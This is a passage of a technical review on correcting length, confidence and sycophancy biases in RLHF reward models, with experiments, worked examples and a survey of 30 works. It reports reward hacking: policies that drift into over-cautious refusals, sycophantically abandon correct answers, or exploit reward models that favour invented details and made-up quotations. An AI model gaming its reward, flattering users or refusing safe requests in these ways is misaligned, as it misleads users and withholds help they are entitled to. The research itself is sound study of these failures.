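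Tests with reversed correlations are poor at detecting over-correction, because a model that had learned to dislike emojis would score even higher. Over-correction is unlikely here, since ties push the model towards indifference. In the simplified model, the researchers also measured reliance on the biased feature in either direction and found that it fell. But the tests provide little evidence about accuracy on ordinary data.

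Constructing the ties is the harder problem. Deleting emojis leaves the rest of a response unchanged, so the two versions are equally good. To make ties that differ in length, the developer has to trust an editor to pad an answer without adding or losing content. Agreement is harder still, because a reply that accepts a false claim and one that rejects it can never be equally good. A developer could make ties that differ only in praise for the user, but these would not address the more serious kind of sycophancy, which is agreeing with false claims. Moya and colleagues assume that ties are available and leave natural preference data for later work.

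### Reweighting the pairs

Reweighting leaves the training pairs unedited but makes some count more than others. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) use measurements to decide which pairs should count more. They train a reward model in the ordinary way, then sample many slightly different settings of its parameters that still fit the data well. For each sample, they record the loss on every training pair and on each part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers.

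Suppose that the samples which do better on a particular training pair tend to do worse on the Hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Giving that pair more weight should then make Hard accuracy worse. The strength of this relationship is the pair's susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A positive value means that more weight on the pair raises the benchmark loss. The developer specifies how the benchmark losses should change, in this case up on Easy and down on Hard, and solves for the smallest change in weights that should produce this. A weight of 1 leaves a pair unchanged. If a weight is negative, the developer swaps the pair's winner and loser. The developer then trains a new reward model on the reweighted data.

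They applied this to Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, with 74,508 pairs from Skywork v0.2. One version used three targets, for Easy, Hard and Normal, the part where both answers have the same style. A second version set those three targets separately for each of five kinds of question. The table gives accuracy on Easy and then Hard, averaged over five training runs.

| Questions | Original weights | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
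|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5%, 29.9% | 65.5%, 65.9% | 88.5%, 42.0% |
| Code | 73.0%, 29.1% | 73.2%, 29.4% | 70.9%, 31.2% |
| Maths | 88.7%, 21.4% | 77.3%, 35.2% | 71.5%, 44.1% |
| Requests to refuse | 99.1%, 96.9% | 92.8%, 99.8% | 98.3%, 97.7% |
| Safe requests to answer | 96.3%, 74.9% | 52.2%, 89.1% | 94.6%, 84.7% |
| Overall | 87.6%, 42.4% | 73.6%, 56.6% | 82.0%, 52.6% |

The three-target version raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points on average, but it removed the style bias almost completely only for chat. It left the bias unchanged for code and reversed it for safe requests. Accuracy on safe requests also fell from 92.2% to 75.4% in the Normal part, where style gives no advantage, so the model had become worse at judging quality apart from style.

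Wang and colleagues traced this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal less than half its length. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and more than a quarter had negative weights, which taught the new model to prefer the refusal. The helpful answers were longer for a good reason, and the reweighting removed the preference for helpfulness along with the preference for length. When the researchers reset these weights to 1, they recovered about two thirds of the lost Easy accuracy on safe requests and kept the gain on Hard. A developer who subtracts a penalty has no comparable way to identify which examples caused a side effect.

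The fifteen-target version largely avoided the problem with safe requests, but its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the three-target version. RewardBench 2 is a better guide to unintended damage than RM-Bench, which supplied both the targets and the test. However, it is not fully independent either, because the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings.

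Neither version made the reward model much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy over all of RM-Bench changed by −0.4 points with three targets and +1.7 with fifteen, so losses on Easy offset most of the gain on Hard. That trade may still be worthwhile, because training will push a policy toward responses where style outweighs correctness in the reward model's score, but the researchers did not train a policy to test this.

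The weights do more than penalise length. Their correlation with the difference in length was only −0.23 in the three-target version, and a reweighting based on length alone did much worse, pushing Hard accuracy above Easy. When reused on other models, the same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 13.6 for the 27-billion one, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing them saves computation, since calculating them took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors. SteerRM, a 2026 method that suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model, needs no retraining and raised Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points on a different model.

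To use reweighting, a developer needs only a benchmark on which the bias shows, not a formula for the bias. CROME (Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) has a similar aim but uses synthetic edited pairs. According to Wang and colleagues, CROME's developers did not test it on RM-Bench, so the two methods are hard to compare.

### When curated data reverses the bias

The largest attempts to debias training data rely on people and AI models to decide which pairs to keep. For the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, developers selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting models as state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias on RM-Bench.

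In the grade-school maths test described earlier, however, three of those models and another leading one penalised length. Padding the correct solution raised the rate at which they preferred a concise wrong one by 7 to 25 percentage points, to between 29% and 44%. They still preferred the padded correct solution in most cases.

Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. This is plausible because pairs in which the longer answer loses can teach a reward model to penalise length instead of ignoring it, as in the bread example. However, the experiment did not establish the cause, because it did not compare models trained with and without the curation. The language model that wrote the verbose solutions might also have introduced mistakes, which a good reward model should penalise. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain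 most of the effect, because removing the length direction from the internal state restored much of the lost accuracy in three of the four models.

These models don't penalise length everywhere, either. As noted earlier, all four models' scores rise with length across RewardBench 2, and the three Skywork models slightly favoured longer answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. Adding more pairs in which the shorter answer wins might correct them on open-ended requests but make them worse at maths, so a developer would need to choose the pairs separately for each kind of prompt.

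## Where does the optimisation pressure go?

Even if a correction stops the reward from favouring length, training still increases the corrected reward, which may favour confident wording or agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can change how far the policy moves along the others. They call this bias substitution when true reward does not improve.

The cause is that traits of the policy's own responses are correlated. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2025) as evidence that language models can hedge and elaborate more when they are unsure. A model's longer answers may therefore be its less confident ones, in which case a correction that favours shorter answers will also favour confident ones.

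### A reward with three terms

Take the reward

r = L + C + q

where L is length, C is expressed confidence and q is true quality, the only one of the three that matters to the user. Among the starting policy's responses, each follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and β is 1. The optimal policy then keeps the same spread, and the mean of each feature becomes the sum of its covariances with the three terms. For confidence, that is

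mean of C = cov(C, L) + var(C) + cov(C, q)

Removing L from the reward deletes the first term in this sum. Confidence therefore changes by −cov(C, L) and, by the same reasoning, quality changes by −cov(q, L). If the reward gave a points per unit of length instead of 1, both changes would be a/β times as large, so stronger optimisation (a smaller β) increases them.

Suppose longer answers tend to be less confident but better, so that length has a covariance of −0.5 with confidence and +0.5 with quality, and suppose confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Before the correction, mean confidence is −0.5 + 1 + 0 = 0.5 and mean quality is 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. The correction brings mean length from 1 back to 0, but it also raises mean confidence to 1 and lowers mean quality to 1.

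Correcting the length bias leaves the reward for confidence unchanged. Before the correction, the reward for length favoured long, hedged answers, and this cancelled half of the push towards confidence. "Redirected pressure" is a loose description, because the correction removes an opposing pressure and adds no new one.

Part of the fall in quality comes from weaker optimisation, because removing the length term shrinks the spread of the rewards. At the same β, the policy's KL divergence drops from 1.5 to 1. The last two columns of the table show results with β adjusted so that every policy has a KL divergence of 1.5.

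| Reward | Confidence, β = 1 | Quality, β = 1 | Confidence, equal KL | Quality, equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L + C + q | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C + q | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| q | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.73 |

At equal KL, removing only the length term still lowers quality, by 0.28 instead of 0.5, and raises confidence even more. Removing both unwanted terms gives the highest quality of the three options. Correcting one bias can therefore be worse than correcting none, even when correcting all of them would be better.

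Other covariances lead to other outcomes. The next table shows what happens at β = 1 when the developer removes the length term.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Neutral substitution |
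| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Over-correction |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

In the over-correction row, the developer subtracts exactly the length term and no more. True reward does not contain that term, but quality still falls because long answers were better on average and the policy now writes fewer of them. Removing half of the term would cause half the loss, and removing any other fraction would not improve quality either.

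Lamparth and colleagues count a change in a second bias as substitution whether that bias grows or shrinks. For example, if length and confidence have a covariance of +0.5, removing the length term would lower confidence by 0.5, and they would still call this substitution if quality did not improve. The label alone therefore does not show that a second bias has grown, and a developer would usually welcome less overconfidence.

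### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with the group-based algorithm GRPO. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the current reward models from the earlier tests, minus λ points per 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each value with different random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set of instructions, with β at 0.02, four answers per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

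They then compared the twelve policies with the starting model. MMLU tested multiple-choice knowledge. On 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the policy wrote its own answer and estimated how likely it was to be right. An AI judge checked each answer against the correct one. To measure sycophancy, the researchers questioned the policy's answers and counted how often it changed them. The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

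| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
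| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |
| Any answer changed | 0.72 | 0.67 (0.63–0.71) | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) | 0.70 (0.66–0.75) |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that stated confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

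The strongest penalty made answers 17% shorter and left accuracy on MMLU steady, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 percentage points. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. The policy also became slightly more confident, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right, as measured by AUROC. Rescaling the confidence figures could not fix this, because AUROC depends only on their order. Training without a penalty left all of these measures close to the starting model's, so the penalty caused the damage.

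Sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues suggest the starting model already gave in so often that there was little room for an increase. That explanation is not very convincing, because a model that abandons 65% of its correct answers could still abandon many more.

### Was it substitution?

The experiment clearly shows that a length penalty can do harm that the usual checks miss. It is less clear that the harm came from optimisation pressure shifting to confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4. The rise in confidence does not explain why the policy got so many more questions wrong.

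The strongest penalty, λ = 8, made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. Training without a penalty had made them only 12 tokens longer, and λ = 4 was enough to remove that growth. The significant losses occurred only at λ = 8, so part of the result may be ordinary over-correction. The 256-token limit complicates the comparison, because unpenalised answers might have grown longer without it.

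At λ = 4, the shifts in accuracy and calibration were in the same direction but smaller, and at or near the boundary of statistical significance. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as an intermediate stage, but four seeds were too few to confirm it. The wide accuracy interval at λ = 8 (29% to 52%) suggests large differences between seeds, since 1,000 questions would give a much narrower interval for a single policy.

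The researchers did not measure whether the policy's reward depended more on stated confidence after the penalty. They infer the link from earlier results, including the finding by Fein and colleagues that this reward model scores direct answers higher than hedged ones. The inference is plausible, but in the three-term example confidence would rise by 0.5 even if it had no effect on the reward, because the change depends only on its covariance with length. The penalty also directly rewards dropping hedges. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is roughly ten tokens long, so omitting it reduces the penalty by about 0.8 points at λ = 8. Lamparth and colleagues propose regressing reward on stated confidence among responses to the same prompt, with length held fixed, which would show whether the reward model rewards confidence itself.

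They also did not count refusals. They consider an increase unlikely, partly because the judge compared answers with the correct ones, but such a judge would mark a refusal as wrong, so more refusals would lower measured accuracy. The rise in average confidence is better evidence against an increase, since refusals would be unlikely to come with high stated confidence. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that this kind of harm is possible but not how common it is.

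### Similar findings elsewhere

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* reports a different problem in PPO runs with a length penalty. According to Lamparth and colleagues, these runs used three other language models and a different reward model. GPT-4's preference for the resulting policies still declined late in training, and the remaining reward hacking took the form of over-cautious refusals. The evidence consists of examples, with no comparison of refusal rates with and without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals. The examples still make the missing refusal counts in the GRPO experiment more important.

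The reweighted training data in the previous section may have had a similar effect when it made a reward model favour short refusals of safe requests. Lamparth and colleagues say the model may have either shifted onto refusals or lost a legitimate preference for longer answers. The cause of the losses in their best-of-64 comparison is also uncertain, because nobody measured confidence or agreement in the selected answers.

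In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues trained a policy on separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. When they gave relevance more weight, answers became shorter and the other two rewards fell, which the researchers interpreted as competition between objectives. This shows that changing the weight of one reward can affect the others, but the effect was measured with the training rewards, not with independent measures of quality.

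Image classifiers show a related effect. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that training a classifier not to rely on one known shortcut made it rely more on another. In the three-term example, the reward for confidence stays fixed and only the policy changes, but here the correction changed the classifier itself. A retrained reward model can shift in the same way, as OffsetBias did when its preference for lists grew. A developer could detect this kind of shift by testing the reward model on edited pairs, without training a policy.

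The reward model in the GRPO experiment has many other biases that a policy could exploit. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested this reward model on rewrites that kept length the same, and found that it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that an AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. Nobody has shown that a length penalty pushes a policy towards any of these features.

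### Are shorter answers more sycophantic?

If agreeing with the user takes fewer words than disagreeing, a length penalty could make a policy more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues tested for this link in an existing dataset from r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault.

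An AI judge labelled 39% of the responses as endorsing what the poster had done. After adjustment for the model and the post, these responses were 124.5 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter than the others, with a 95% interval of 108.9 to 140.0 characters. Endorsing responses were shorter on average for six of the eight models.

A second measure in the dataset, each model's separate verdict on whether the poster was at fault, showed no reliable link with response length. The models cleared the poster 44% of the time, and when they did, their open-ended responses were 15.0 characters shorter, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer. The verdict and the judge's label agreed for only 72% of responses. The label is more relevant here because it describes the text whose length the researchers measured.

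In the three-term example, a negative covariance like this would make sycophancy rise when a developer removes the reward for length. But the formula uses the covariance among one policy's responses to the same prompt, and the dataset has only one open-ended response per model and post. The estimate therefore reflects differences between models and posts, and the covariance among one model's responses to a single post might be different.

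Other evidence conflicts even on whether length and sycophancy rise together. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm Can Reduce Accuracy and Increase Sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training for warmth made models more sycophantic but shortened their responses from 877 to 734 characters. But in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues found that training a policy to exploit a bias towards either length or sycophancy also increased the other. Lamparth and colleagues report both results. In *The Granularity Gap*, described earlier, the direction of the relationship varied with the kind of prompt.

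Differences between prompts may explain much of this disagreement. A reply can endorse someone's behaviour in a few words, but may need several sentences to defend a false claim. A single length penalty could therefore increase sycophancy on requests for personal advice and reduce it elsewhere, with little change on average. The null result in the GRPO experiment does not rule this out, because the experiment measured only whether the policy abandoned its answers when challenged.

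### Why a fixed audit set cannot settle it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed audit set can always distinguish between success, substitution and over-correction. This holds even if the score uses the original reward, the corrected reward, every measured feature and the true quality of every response. The result applies to accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench, the correlation of reward with length, and any combination of such measures.

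The proof uses the three-term example and assumes that length, confidence and quality are independent in the audit set. A regression on that set gives a slope of 1 on length, and the developer removes exactly that term. The developer then applies the corrected reward to starting policies with different covariances, as in the table of outcomes. The audit responses, their scores and their true quality are the same for every policy, so any measure computed from them is also the same. But the outcome ranges from success to harmful substitution, depending on which policy the developer trains.

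The example uses normal distributions and linear relationships only because they make it easy to calculate. A single counterexample is enough to prove that no score works in every case. The argument does depend on the assumption that correlations in the audit responses can differ from those in the starting policy's responses. This is usually true, because developers use the same benchmark to test reward models for many different policies.

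The theorem does not show how often audit scores mislead. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, then optimised a policy against each. Lamparth and colleagues report that the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policy's results in this experiment was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Audit scores are therefore informative, although the experiment did not test bias corrections.

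The theorem also applies to DPO when a developer corrects the reward implied by a trained policy, provided that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the audit score. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same problem in methods that change the DPO loss or the training pairs, but do not prove it separately.

The choice of audit set can also change the correction. In another example, Lamparth and colleagues add a squared length term to the reward, so its slope with respect to length depends on how long the answers are. Length has a covariance of 0.3 with confidence and 0.2 with quality, and β is 4. The reward model and starting policy stay the same while the audit set varies. If the audit answers have the same average length as the starting policy's, the fitted slope is 1.0, and subtracting it lowers quality by 0.10. If they are 1.5 standard deviations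 shorter on average, the fitted slope is −1.4. Subtracting this negative slope adds reward for length, which raises quality by 0.14 and confidence by 0.21.

The theorem does not apply if the audit responses come from the starting policy and the developer knows β, because the audit set then contains the correlations that determine the outcome. The developer can weight each response by exp(r/β), rescale the weights to sum to one for each prompt, and use them to calculate average confidence and quality. The developer can then repeat this with the corrected reward to estimate how the correction would change these averages under the optimal policy, without training that policy. This still requires a measure of true quality for each response.

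This works poorly when optimisation is strong. At β = 0.05, a response that scores 0.5 higher than another gets about 22,000 times its weight, so a few responses can determine the estimate. If the optimised policy would mostly write answers that the starting policy almost never produces, the audit set may not contain any of them. In that case, the developer has to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and measure its responses directly.

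## How can one tell too little correction from too much?

Training a policy is expensive, so it makes sense to look for bad corrections first by testing the corrected scores on fixed responses. A correction can pass these tests and still be bad, as the audit-set theorem shows, so the developer also has to optimise a policy and examine what it writes.

### Testing the scores

The first measurement is the within-prompt correlation between reward and the unwanted feature, taken before and after the correction. The developer samples several responses to each prompt from the starting model, calculates the correlation for each prompt and averages the results. With 64 responses to each of 512 prompts, the standard error is about 0.006 if the true correlation is zero, so an average of 0.03 is unlikely to be chance. With four responses per prompt, the standard error rises to about 0.026, and chance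 could easily produce the same average.

If the within-prompt correlation changes sign after correction, the correction has reversed the reward model's preference. Zero is not necessarily the target, because some of the preference may be justified by answer quality, and the size of the correlation doesn't measure how much. Lamparth and colleagues also suggest comparing the within-prompt correlation with the pooled one. If the pooled correlation is large and the within-prompt one is small, most of the apparent bias consists of differences between prompts, which don't affect optimisation.

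A test for length bias needs pairs in which the right answer is the longer one as well as pairs in which it is the shorter one. If the right answer is always shorter, a reward model that always chooses the shorter answer gets a perfect score, so the test can't detect over-correction.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides both kinds of pair for 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. In the three Easy pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the three Normal pairs the styles match, and in the three Hard pairs the wrong answer is more elaborate.

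In one example, a reward model scored answers about Schrödinger's cat, which illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

Suppose an uncorrected reward model scores 90% on Easy, 75% on Normal and 45% on Hard. The table gives four illustrative results after a correction.

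| Easy | Normal | Hard | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 52% | Too little correction |
| 76% | 75% | 74% | Style has little effect on the choice |
| 55% | 75% | 86% | The correction has reversed the bias |
| 65% | 64% | 63% | Style has little effect, but the model recognises fewer right answers |

Averaging the three parts would hide most of these differences. The best reward model that Liu and colleagues tested scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, for an average of 70.1%. These 2024 scores are now only of historical interest.

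A good RM-Bench score doesn't rule out a length bias, because some pairs differ in both length and formatting, and opposite biases can partly cancel. A developer can separate the two biases by scoring each of the nine kinds of pair individually. Pairs that set a concise answer against a detailed plain-text one test for length bias, and pairs that set plain text against formatted text test for formatting bias. In the chat questions, wrong answers are longer than right ones even when the styles match (406 tokens against 351 for detailed plain text). A length penalty could therefore raise Normal accuracy on these questions without improving the model's judgement.

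A test for sycophancy needs users who are wrong, to detect too little correction, and users who are right, to detect too much. Fein and colleagues found that removing the agreement direction could not reduce harmful agreement without reducing useful agreement or causing other trade-offs. A test with only mistaken users would miss the loss of useful agreement.

The developer should then test prompts that need a long answer. RM-Bench includes 157 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. It counts a full answer as right and a refusal as wrong, so a correction that pushes the reward model towards short refusals should lower its accuracy on these requests. For other prompts, an expert could list the points that a complete answer must cover, and an editor could delete some of them from a complete answer. The corrected reward model should still score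 the complete version higher. This comparison doesn't show how much extra length is worth when the additional points are useful but optional.

The last check on fixed responses is to measure the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. A correction can shrink this spread, which weakens training, as described earlier, or it can widen it. In an example from Lamparth and colleagues, subtracting the length term raises the standard deviation by about a quarter, because that term had partly cancelled two others. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure either change. The developer can multiply the corrected rewards by a constant to restore the original spread, unless the training program already divides rewards by their standard deviation.

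### Measuring the policy

A reward model's score on fixed responses does not reliably predict how good a policy it will produce. Ivison and colleagues (2024), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained the same starting model with each of four reward models. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the weakest policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. The policies' average results differed by only 1.2 points and came from single runs, so this is weak evidence on its own.

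To test a correction, the developer optimises the same starting model twice, once against the original reward and once against the corrected one. This can be done with best-of-N sampling or a short training run with PPO or GRPO. Best-of-N takes less compute, but it depends only on how the reward ranks the responses, so only the training run shows the effects of a change in the spread of the scores.

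The measure of true reward has to be independent of the reward model. Answers that a program can check are the safest choice. Lamparth and colleagues advise against giving an AI judge the same specification as the reward, because the judge would tend to approve the same mistakes. Using more than one measure also helps. In their GRPO experiment, accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady while accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 15 percentage points.

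The developer also needs to measure features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and suggest adding formatting and hedging. The developer should measure refusals too, because a policy can shorten its responses by refusing to answer.

Testing more features produces more false alarms. If a developer tests ten independent features at the 5% level and none has changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real substitution. Repeating the run with new random seeds would usually show whether a change is real.

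All of this should be done with at least two starting models from different families, because the same corrected reward can help one policy and harm another. RewardBench 2, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that high-scoring reward models can fail to train good policies when the reward model and the policy come from different base models.

### Adjusting evaluations for length and style

On open-ended prompts, an AI judge that favours long answers can mark a policy down for dropping its padding. Length-controlled AlpacaEval tries to remove this effect by regression. Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers model m to the baseline model b on instruction x as

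σ( θ_m − θ_b + k · tanh(Δ/s) + (a_m − a_b) · d_x )

Here θ is a model's general quality, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient k measures how strongly length affects the judgement, and the tanh function makes the effect level off for large differences. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, d_x, which can affect the two models differently. To get the controlled win rate, the developer sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

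For example, suppose the model's quality term is 0.4 below the baseline's, its longer answers add 0.6, and the instruction term is zero. The judge then prefers the model's answers 55% of the time, since σ(0.2) is 0.55. Without the length term, the rate is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking models for concise or detailed answers. The baseline GPT-4 version's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment worked less well for an earlier GPT-4 version, whose length-controlled rate was 21.6% with concise answers and 33.8% with detailed ones. Some of that difference may reflect answer quality, because a concise answer can leave out something useful.

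*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar result for a model based on Llama-3-8B. Its controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length requested in the prompt changed. Several of the gains described earlier are smaller than this six-point range, including the 2 to 4 points for FiMi-RM. The models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gain of that size could come from a change in length alone. A developer should therefore also compare policies at equal length. Hu and colleagues make this possible with five sets of reference answers, which cover lengths up to 1,000 words in bands of 200.

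Corrections for length bias can also undermine the regression. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of length requires some long and some short answers from every model. If a corrected policy almost always writes less than the baseline, the regression can't separate the effect of brevity on its win rate from the effect of quality. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this problem. The paper suggests prompting the model for longer or shorter answers when its answers would otherwise vary too little in length.

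A developer could also exploit the adjustment by cutting off answers on which a model does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length and cancel them. Dubois and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising large values of the length coefficient k, so the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

Chatbot Arena's style control applies the same idea to votes from the public. It adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

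P(A beats B) = σ( θ_A − θ_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … )

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the amount of bold type, and each w is the weight voters give it. The ranking uses only θ. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that length is the dominant style factor in these votes and that controlling for it substantially changes the ranking. All models share the same weights, so the estimate doesn't depend on each model writing both long and short answers. However, sharing the weights assumes that length influences voters equally whichever model wrote the answer.

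Both adjustments can remove credit for quality that came with the extra length. Since each produces a single score per model, neither shows whether a policy has become more confident or more sycophantic.

### Varying the strength

If the corrected policy's true reward is no higher than the uncorrected policy's, the correction may be too strong or may have removed the wrong thing. Lamparth and colleagues propose applying only a fraction c of it:

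r′ = r − c · f(φ)

Here f(φ) is the full correction, so c = 0 gives the original reward and c = 1 gives the fully corrected one. They vary c between 0 and 1. Testing values above 1 would also show whether the full correction is too weak. The table gives three illustrative curves, with true reward measured as the percentage of right answers.

| Fraction c | Correction too weak | Correction too strong | No fraction helps |
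|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 52% | 54% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 55% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| 1 | 57% | 48% | 42% |
| 1.25 | 58% | 43% | 39% |

In the second curve, half the correction gives a higher true reward than none, but the full correction gives a lower one. The full correction is therefore too strong, and the developer can keep part of it. In the third curve, even a quarter of the correction lowers true reward, either because it removes useful signal or because it moves the policy towards another bias. Measuring other features helps to distinguish these cases. A clear rise in confidence would suggest a shift to another bias, while no change in any measured feature would make lost signal more likely.

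Lamparth and colleagues hold β fixed during the sweep, which can make a good correction look harmful. In the earlier worked example, true quality was 0.3L + u and the reward was 0.5L + u, so the right penalty was 0.2L. Suppose L and u follow normal distributions, u has a variance of 0.25, and β is 1. The policy's average true quality is then 0.40 with no penalty, 0.34 with the right one and 0.25 with a penalty of 0.5L. Quality falls throughout this range because each increase in the penalty shrinks the reward's spread, which weakens the optimisation.

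The result changes if the developer restores the original spread each time, which in this example also keeps the KL divergence the same. Average quality then rises from 0.400 with no penalty to 0.412 with the right one, and falls to 0.354 with a penalty of 0.5L. Quality now peaks at the right penalty, but the gain is small and would be hard to detect in a real experiment. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a spread-preserving version of the correction elsewhere in their paper, and the sweep is a good place to use it.

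Random variation can also create a false peak, since the best of five noisy results will often look better than no correction. The developer should choose c on one set of prompts and confirm it on another, using several seeds if the test involves training. The sweep takes much less compute with best-of-N, because the developer can generate the responses once and rescore them for each value of c.

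The GRPO experiment tested a small range of length penalties. Halving the strongest penalty didn't raise open-ended accuracy above that of the unpenalised policy, which is evidence against the explanation that the penalty was simply too strong. But the researchers tried nothing weaker than λ = 4, so a smaller penalty might still have helped.

### What published tests leave out

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it or over-correcting.

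| Finding | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but the checks on other features were inadequate | 12 |
| Undetermined | 13 |

The five losses vary in strength. Two concern the same method, balancing the training data for length, which Singhal and colleagues introduced and Bu and colleagues tested as a baseline. Singhal and colleagues had mixed results, with policies trained with balanced data winning 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on one dataset and 57% on another.

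The third loss comes from Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO. On summaries, with β at 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues call the change statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each setting had only one training run. The other two losses, for curve fitting and direction removal, come from Lamparth and colleagues' own best-of-64 tests.

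Among the twelve works with gains, a few measured a second feature. Refusals of harmless requests, for example, were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common with CROME than with the uncorrected reward model. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the optimised policy's responses, although a length penalty is likely to affect it. The thirteen undetermined works either did not measure the policy's true reward or did not isolate the effect of the correction. Papadatos and Freedman, for instance, did not measure the quality of the feedback that their penalised reward selected.

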